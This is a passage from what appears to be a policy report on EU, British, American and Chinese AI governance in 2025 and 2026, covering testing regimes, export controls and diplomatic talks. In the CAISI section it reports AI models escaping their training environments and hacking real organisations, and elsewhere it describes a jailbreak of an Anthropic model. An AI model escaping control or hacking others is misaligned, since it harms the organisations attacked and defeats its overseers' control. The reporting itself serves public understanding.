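In March, some members of the European Parliament complained that the code's third draft described tests for large-scale discrimination and disinformation as "entirely voluntary", and suspected that the Commission wanted to please Trump, according to Fortune (2025). In the final version, neither danger is among the four that developers must always examine, although they are still expected to look for other risks to fundamental rights. If American pressure did soften the code, it probably softened the parts closest to Vance's complaints about censorship and ideology.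 Lobbying is another possible cause. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting.

Most of the leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, which covers catastrophic risk, and not those on copyright and transparency. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the AI Act, and a developer of an advanced model can be fined up to 3% of its annual sales for breaking it.

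The EU published the code because it already wanted one, but it did so while Trump was threatening tariffs in a trade dispute. Publishing it despite that threat makes the code a fairly credible signal, though partly of European determination to make its own laws. The code is also a useful hedge, because Trump had ended the American duty to report on frontier models, and European regulators can still make demands of American developers if CAISI stops testing. But the experts began writing the code before Trump won the election, so distrust of his administration cannot be why it exists.

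### The delay to the AI Act

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The delay would last up to 16 months, depending on when technical standards and other support were ready, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The Parliament and EU governments replaced this flexible timetable with fixed dates, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

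| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The dates for the rules that bear most directly on catastrophic risk therefore did not change. The amendment also banned more uses of AI and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the changes for a broad pause in European regulation. Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, was disappointed that the changes were not broader and called them "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

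There is some evidence of American pressure. The US Mission asked for a halt in April, and Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement of application* named the United States among those pressing for a delay. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 7 November that it was responding to concerns from industry and member states, and that the decision was not up to a third country (Bloomberg Government's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025)). He would probably have said this even if American pressure had played a part, since admitting it would have been humiliating.

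The missing standards are harder to dismiss as a reason for the delay. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies in May 2023 for technical standards on high-risk AI. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline that August, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Without the delay, companies would have had to comply in August 2026 with no agreed technical way of doing so. Euronews (2025) reported that Virkkunen gave this reason a week before the proposal, when she asked how the EU could support its industries "when we don't have the standards in place".

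The EU had also begun moving towards lighter rules before Trump's return. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, warned in a 2024 report that Europe was falling behind in innovation, and the Commission began turning the report's recommendations into a programme in January 2025. The November proposals were its seventh simplification package, with a target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25% by the end of 2029, according to the European Commission (2025).

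The Commission also proposed letting companies use more personal data to train AI, a change that missing standards do not explain. More than 120 civil society groups called the package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Alexandra Geese, a Green member of the European Parliament, said it would sacrifice Europeans' protection to benefit American technology companies.

What the EU changed still suggests that American pressure was not the main cause. The EU kept the code of practice, which American officials had singled out, and gave way on rules that European companies and governments also wanted to postpone. Mügge and Saari had suggested in February 2025 that looser rules might be intended to help European firms grow and so reduce dependence on American ones. Some officials may have hoped for this, but a delay that applies to all firms is a weak way to achieve it.

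### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the Paris statement. The renamed institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle nevertheless says the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, says it had focused on security "from the start".

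The American renaming came almost four months after Kyle's, so if either government copied the other, Lutnick copied Kyle. But Kyle had heard Vance, and dropping bias and free speech removed the two subjects most likely to annoy the new administration. British officials had an obvious reason to avoid annoying it, because their testers depended on American companies for models and on American colleagues for joint work. The new name may therefore have been a hedge, but while other European hedges sought independence, this one helped Britain stay close to an ally whose politics had changed.

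Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other parts of the department were dealing with bias, and that the institute would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He then cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and said that Britain must not ignore this. Lutnick's statement in June contained nothing similar. Kyle had no need to include the passage if he wanted only to please Washington, although he may have meant it to reassure Onwurah's committee.

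Technology experts told The Independent that the British government was "pivoting away from 'safety'" (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the AI Security Institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory because it thought the government was moving towards military uses of frontier AI, which has security flaws of its own. These critics worried about what Britain had dropped or might do next, and few of their objections concerned its work on catastrophic misuse.

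A delay to British legislation probably mattered more than the name. During the week of the Paris summit, Kyle said that Britain would go ahead with compulsory testing, but by July he had postponed a broader AI bill until the next session of Parliament, which lawyers expected to begin around May 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2025). The government may have waited because it wanted good relations with Washington, because it was adding new subjects to the bill, or both. In the meantime, the British institute, like CAISI, still depended on companies' consent.

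### Deregulation on both sides or common ground on testing

The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung concluded that the United States and the EU were both retreating from regulating the risks of AI, and competing when they should have been working together. The German Marshall Fund agreed that Europeans perceived an American retreat, but argued that they had more opportunities to cooperate with Americans than they thought, especially on catastrophic risk.

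The two disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly discuss different risks. The Böll analysis is about privacy, discrimination, jobs and the environment, and both governments loosened rules or proposed to on several of these. Its account fits frontier models poorly, because the EU's duties for their developers took effect in August 2025, during the supposed retreat, and CAISI was still testing for some of the same dangers. Europeans therefore had good reason to see the two governments moving together on issues such as biased hiring software, but not on biological weapons.

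The German Marshall Fund found much of its common ground in the American states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has an almost identical law. California's publication requirements are stricter than the European code's, but the EU can impose far larger fines. A fine of 3% of annual sales would be $300 million for a developer with sales of $10 billion. A company that operates in both places has to satisfy both sets of rules, so some alignment can happen without a treaty or White House support.

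However, these laws are poor evidence that the White House is concerned. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy. He exempted laws on child safety, but not those on catastrophic risk. The German Marshall Fund reported that many legal experts expected court challenges to the order, because only Congress can override state laws in this way. It advised European officials to build ties with the state agencies that enforce the new rules, including California's emergency services office and New York's financial regulator.

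## The partial American return to model testing in 2026 and the response of allies

The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had already alarmed the White House by the time members of the European Parliament debated the model in May 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, by the former Pentagon cyber strategist Matthew Ferren, describes a "remarkable about-face" from deregulation to a policy that gave more weight to risk. Over the next six months the administration expanded government testing, cut off foreigners' access to two American models and asked companies to withhold new models from British testers. Allies had more evidence of American concern than in 2025, but it was harder to interpret.

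### Agreements with three more developers

On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let its staff test their models before release and study them afterwards. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often provided versions with weaker safeguards or none. These versions help testers measure dangerous capabilities, because a model that refuses to explain how to attack a water plant may still be capable of explaining it. The agreements allowed testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies could take part.

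MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities. CAISI could hardly have run 40 evaluations in the few weeks after Mythos appeared in April, so most of this work must have begun earlier. The alarm about hacking expanded a testing programme that had continued after CAISI was renamed in 2025.

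### The order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the White House had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony, but Trump cancelled it hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, adds that David Sacks, by then the former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns.

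Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, disputed Trump's reasoning. Before Chinese developers release a model, they have to ask it thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, and it must answer at least 90% acceptably. Some waited months for approval after the rule took effect in 2023, yet Chinese companies largely caught up with American ones over the following years. They might have caught up faster without the rule, which was written for censorship rather than to prevent catastrophe. But the rule is far more demanding than anything Trump had been asked to sign, so the Chinese experience makes it hard to believe that a voluntary test would have caused the United States to lose its lead.

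Trump signed the order privately on 2 June. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* notes that the government review period fell from 90 days in the unsigned draft to 30. Little else seems to have changed, since *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the text nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted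 partners", and help choose those partners. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which may come before public release, although Sheehan and Breaking Defense (2026) both describe the period as running up to public release.

The order invites comparison with the one Trump revoked on his first day in office.

| | Biden's order (October 2023) | Trump's order (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
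| Developers' part | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access |
| What officials receive | Training plans, security measures and test results | The model itself |
| Dangers that define a covered model | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; evasion of human control | Hacking |
| Threshold | Computing power used in training, until Commerce chose another | Result on a classified test |
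| Who decides which models qualify | Department of Commerce | Director of the NSA |
| Power to stop a release | None | None, and the order rules out using it to create a licence |

Trump's order improves on Biden's by letting officials test a model themselves instead of reading its developer's findings. It also bases the review on a model's capabilities, whereas Biden's order used computing power as a proxy. But it covers much less. For example, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI's agreements fill part of this gap because they cover national security risks in general, though the order never mentions CAISI and gives its parent agency only a consulting role.

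In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray considered the choice of an intelligence agency to evaluate commercial AI significant. It also warned that a voluntary scheme with review periods and a privileged tier of partners could become one that companies would not dare to refuse.

### Two American models withdrawn for 18 days

On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in writing that it needed a licence to provide its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person. The requirement applied both inside the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called Lutnick's order unprecedented.

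Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reconstructs the day before Lutnick acted. Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon checked the claim before Lutnick acted on it. Ferren mentions a second reported worry, that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models.

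Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and the company said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that American officials and the British AI Security Institute had helped to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that no tester had found a method that defeated them broadly. It argued that no company could release a frontier model if held to the standard applied to Fable.

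Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but its argument is good if the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, because withdrawing the model then protected nobody. Officials may instead have taken a narrow failure as a warning that someone would find a broader one in a model with far greater abilities. Lutnick's letter did not give details of the concern, so outsiders could not tell whether this was the reasoning.

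The legal basis was also doubtful. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server. Rasser reports that one of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. The administration let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again a week before the controls ended, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

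GovCon Wire reported that Anthropic made four commitments to the government as part of the settlement, including one to expand officials' access to models before release. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quoted Lutnick as saying his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Trump's order had stated four weeks earlier that it did not authorise any system of prior approval. Export law was a separate power, so there was no formal contradiction, but other developers could now see what might happen to a company whose model worried the government.

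On its face, the June order was the strongest costly signal of concern about AI dangers in Trump's second term. The administration withdrew a product that American companies and hundreds of millions of people were using, and gave foreign buyers a reason to look elsewhere. It would have had little reason to do that if it thought the dangers were imaginary. But much of the cost fell on Anthropic, which was already in dispute with the Pentagon, and Rasser acknowledges that some would call the order retaliation. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which spite towards Anthropic does not explain.

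Export law reaches only foreigners, and the administration had no statute that let it stop a domestic release, so Lutnick may have used the power he had, whatever he was afraid of. The ban's basis in nationality is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of an attempt to keep a valuable technology at home, even though a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal.

### "Self-policing" and the weakening of CAISSI

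CAISI, the institution with the most experience of testing models, meanwhile lost two directors. The administration hired the first in April and dismissed them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned in July after three months, with no reason given (Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*).

The first widely reported cases of AI systems breaking out of tests and attacking real organisations also came that summer. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several. In July a group of OpenAI models escaped their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations the same month, and models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot later did similar things. These incidents were small,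 but they involved loss of control, the danger that American officials had most consistently omitted from their statements since January 2025.

Trump did not treat them as a reason to change course. He wrote on social media that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that his own leadership and regulatory powers were protection enough. In late September he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this even with the position of Xi, who was visiting Washington that week. On 29 September companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, where Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

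Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Six developers are taking part, and Clayton may let the industry create its own organisation to set safety and security standards (Daws (2026), *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). On 9 October the Force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. If enforced, this requirement would partly replace the reporting duty that lapsed with Biden's order, and it could cover escapes like those of the summer. It is unclear what penalty, if any, a company would face for failing to report an incident.

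The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had also signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence". By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that the centre still had no permanent director and that the head of NIST was filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, which members of Congress had begun asking about in August. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices.

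Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings on hacking or biological weapons to suit the industry. Others thought that an office closer to the president might gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, and foreign governments would mainly notice the lack of published findings. A centre that reports privately might be doing more and better testing than before, but outsiders could not verify this.

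### The dispute over British access

Britain had the most to lose from American secrecy. Soon after its AI Security Institute opened in 2023, leading developers had begun letting it test their models before release, and its staff had worked on Fable in the spring. On 24 September, two days after Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop giving the institute new models until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

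The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal policy on computer security. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that, according to Politico's sources, the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Asked why the Americans should go first, a senior official said, "Because they're American companies", and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

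Anthropic had already held back its latest model, Mythos 5.1. It said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the government to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as possible. Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, so either the request was older than the reports of it or the company had another reason the first time.

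The official's claim that the policy was an old one is hard to check. British and American testers both worked on Fable before its launch in June, though the Americans may have started earlier. The June order does include a voluntary arrangement for the government to see each covered model before "other trusted partners" do. The White House seems to have extended that sequence to an allied government's laboratory and turned the voluntary arrangement into a request that companies evidently found hard to refuse.

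The Americans had a reasonable security argument for testing first. A model that can find flaws in American hospitals and power stations could be used to attack them until their operators fix those flaws, and every additional copy or user makes a leak more likely. Yet the extra risk from the British institute was probably small. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the AI companies themselves could not prevent a hostile state from stealing their models. The delay also weakened safety testing, because British testers might have found dangers that the Americans missed, and CAISSI had neither a director nor much money. Limiting the number of expert testers made more sense if the administration mainly feared that a hacking tool would leak than if it feared everything a new model might do.

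On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and that the institute would again get unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The White House did not explain the change. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described it as a "softer stance" on international safety work, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant presented it as America giving way to Britain. American officials may also have finished their review, or the new Force may have disagreed with the office that made the request.

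The block lasted less than three weeks after it became public, so it probably had little direct effect on testing. British officials already knew that their access depended on the companies' goodwill, and they will have learned from the block that it also depended on the White House's.

### Catastrophe, cyberattack or a strategic asset

Observers could interpret the partial return to testing as renewed American concern about catastrophic risk, as concern about hacking alone, or as an effort to control a strategic asset. Most who wrote about it were Washington analysts or journalists. There is less evidence of what allied governments thought, and most of it concerns access.

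Reuters came closest to the first view, writing in October that Trump's resistance to binding safety requirements appeared to be shifting. The new demand for incident reports and the reversal on Britain support this, as does the report on AI risks that Trump has commissioned from his council of science advisers. But even after the June order and the shutdown, Gold thought the White House was "lonely" in its opposition to government rules. The German Marshall Fund saw "mixed messages" on safety from a president whose review system was voluntary only in name. Butcher welcomed the return of British access but still thought the two governments were plainly divided over regulation.

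Sheehan and Ferren both described the new policy as a response to hacking, and the documents support this. The June order's test measures only hacking, the shutdown followed a jailbreak that exposed software flaws, and the request about Britain came from the cyber office. This is a real change from 2025. AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or power grids could be catastrophic, so a government that acts against them is addressing part of the catastrophic risk. But very little of what the US government had done was better explained by fear of AI systems escaping control than by concern about hacking.

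According to Ferren, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders in June that the ban on foreign users showed the danger of relying on American models. This concern did not depend on why the United States had imposed the ban. Ferren expected allies to avoid American AI if Washington kept restricting it without warning. As a remedy, Rasser proposed a review agency created by law. Allies would recognise the agency's findings, and it would recognise their reviews in return.

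The last two readings are largely compatible. The ability to break into computer networks makes a model both dangerous and valuable, and officials who see it that way will want to examine the model first, use it to repair their own systems and decide who else gets it. Vance had made much the same point in Paris with his story about Lafayette's sword. Both motives would lead the administration to treat allies similarly, except when sharing a model would make everyone safer. The British case was one such situation, and the administration made different decisions about it in September and October.

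British ministers meanwhile acted as though they could not leave the matter to Washington. Burnham promised at the United Nations to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common safety standards. On 12 October, the day after the news of the reversal, Narayan was due to say in London that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, and to announce that operators of critical infrastructure would have to report more AI-related security breaches. His speech was aimed at the companies, but Trump had asked them to police themselves two weeks earlier.

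## The US-China AI talks of 2026 and Chinese doubts about American sincerity

Chinese officials had wanted Washington to return to regular talks on AI, and in May 2026 they got a promise of them. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November, and each time one or both governments announced some form of cooperation on AI. Yet ten days before the second meeting, China's foreign ministry and state media attacked an American proposal to slow AI development. Many Chinese experts were by then worried about dangerous AI and ready to discuss it with Americans, but they still distrusted the Americans' motives for raising the subject.

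### What the two governments announced

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Asked what kind, he said "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists.

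The Chinese foreign ministry did not give its account until 19 May, when it said the presidents had held "constructive exchanges on AI" and agreed to launch a dialogue between governments, as quoted in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). It did not describe the dialogue's scope, so both governments had confirmed only that officials would talk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* found a similar difference across the summit, with the Americans stressing transactions and the Chinese stressing status and rules of conduct.

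Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the first joint wording. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, whose wording is so similar that officials must have negotiated the text together.

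The remaining differences are small. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by" November, while in the Chinese text they agreed to establish it and would meet "in" November. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Because the two accounts differ even on what to call the technology, outsiders should be careful with claims that only one government made.

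Neither text defines an incident or specifies what one government must tell the other, a gap that Berkowitz pointed out. The channel could still be useful if, for example, an AI agent built on an American model escaped a test and broke into a Chinese bank, much as several models had broken into American organisations that summer. Chinese officials might take it for an American attack, and a quick call could prevent them from retaliating. But nothing in the text obliges Washington to make that call, and a government with no fear of AI could have agreed to the channel while giving up almost nothing. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, even said the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments". Greer may have regarded the dialogue as something the presidents had already agreed in May.

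The two militaries separately promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management showed an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Wang was commenting on US-China relations in general and said nothing about whether Americans were afraid of AI.

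The third meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that Trump said afterwards the two sides had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described the guardrails as "minimum" and reported that the presidents had discussed superintelligence without defining it. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, a contrast newspapers had also drawn in September.

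The next day, Bessent made the most concrete claim, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he described a weaker rule, under which neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The first version would seem to forbid air defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, while the second forbids something that neither army is likely to do. No written statement released after the talks contained either version, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge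 of military AI*.

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but the White House published it. The 2026 meetings gave the two countries a written promise to talk, which they had lacked for two years. The only new limit on the use of AI, however, was oral and came from one American official. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", so more documents may follow. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. It is unclear whether their officials held the separate exchange on AI promised for November.

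### What Chinese experts wanted from the talks

Chinese specialists published a good deal about AI around the May summit. AI Safety in China summarised the views of three scholars and one think tank, all of whom wanted to work with the United States on specific dangers.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made the most modest proposal. She called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and preferred narrow subjects on which the two countries clearly share a risk. Their specialists could compare methods of testing models, run joint or parallel exercises, agree on terms and set up a way to communicate about incidents. She worried that AI would help non-state groups carry out cyber and biological attacks, and that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. The September incident channel was close to what she had asked for, though there is no evidence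 that either government got the idea from her.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the Lima statement, first to other nuclear powers such as Britain, France and Russia and then through the United Nations. He also wanted Washington and Beijing to turn the statement into detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk. He thought they could not ban AI from nuclear command systems altogether, so they would have to agree on red lines for its use there. The non-military issues he raised included loss of control over AI agents, misuse by terrorists and the effect of AI on jobs.

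Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set three conditions for any exchange. It had to be mutual, with both sides sharing incident reports and testing methods, because China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. It had to be limited to serious risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Poorer countries also had to have a place in global governance.

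CICIR, the security-linked think tank, made the most ambitious case in its essay, arguing that only China and the United States had the capacity and influence to lead the world towards effective AI governance. It warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how quickly capabilities were advancing.

As summarised, none of the four argued that Americans had become more or less worried about catastrophe. Xiao complained that talk of an AI race weakens incentives for safety and increases mistrust, which could apply to both countries. Sun's plan relies on Trump honouring a statement Biden had made. Cai showed the most suspicion of American motives. She warned that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange, which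 suggests she doubted that American officials raised security only because they feared accidents.

All of them were probably more polite because they published within days of Trump's arrival, when the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, was also describing AI safety as a challenge the two countries shared. CICIR's own Li Yan had been much harsher about Washington only months earlier. Cai had also written, with Wang Yibo, that Trump puts power ahead of safety. She evidently thought cooperation worthwhile even with a government she believed to be less concerned about safety than Biden's, but her doubts about that concern led her to attach conditions.

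### Chips as a test of sincerity

The Fudan University analysis, by three researchers at Cai's centre, examined American motives in more detail. It identified three aims in Bessent's remarks. The first was to keep the American lead, and Bessent said that Washington could discuss AI with Beijing precisely because "we are in the lead". The second was to keep powerful models from non-state actors, which put no limit on either government. The third was to put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world". The researchers saw the second aim as common ground, since criminals could also attack China's banks and power grids. They interpreted the third as a contest over who writes the world's rules, the arrangement that Cai had rejected.

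They also thought the American side had publicly treated China as an equal for the first time. Bessent's words only partly support this, since he also said the Chinese were "substantially behind us".

The researchers called advanced chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. Around the time of the summit, Washington had reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 chips for each. American rules from January gave the government part of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made Chinese buyers worry about tampering and backdoors. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by the time the researchers wrote. In November, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China and blamed Chinese efforts to build a domestic supply.

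Chip sales are a poor test of concern about AI, though they are easier to verify than intentions. A government that feared powerful AI, and doubted that a rival would handle it safely, would have good reason to restrict the chips used to train it. Under the Fudan test, it would look less sincere than a government that sold as many chips as possible because it thought the danger imaginary. The test does measure whether Washington will let China develop, which matters most to many Chinese writers.

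The Americans did badly by this standard in November. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. A Chinese reader who had adopted the Fudan test would have disagreed with Bessent's statement that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

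### Amodei's essay and the charge of containment

The most heated Chinese reaction of the year was to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by a private citizen, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media gave them some coverage, and officials said nothing. That changed after Amodei's essay appeared, as Zhuang (2026) recounts in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a Carnegie Endowment study written with Matt Sheehan.

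Amodei asked AI companies to slow down. He also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, to stop smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, and to crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. He warned that Americans and everyone else would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead.

The two sets of requests belong to one argument. A country that slows its developers loses some of its lead, so the size of the lead limits how long it can go slowly without falling behind. In May, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the American frontier. On a crude calculation, American developers could stop for about eight months before Chinese developers working at full speed caught up. If chip controls widened the gap to 16 months, the Americans would have twice as long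 to work on safety. Amodei expected his measures to widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years, and accepted that a global slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation.

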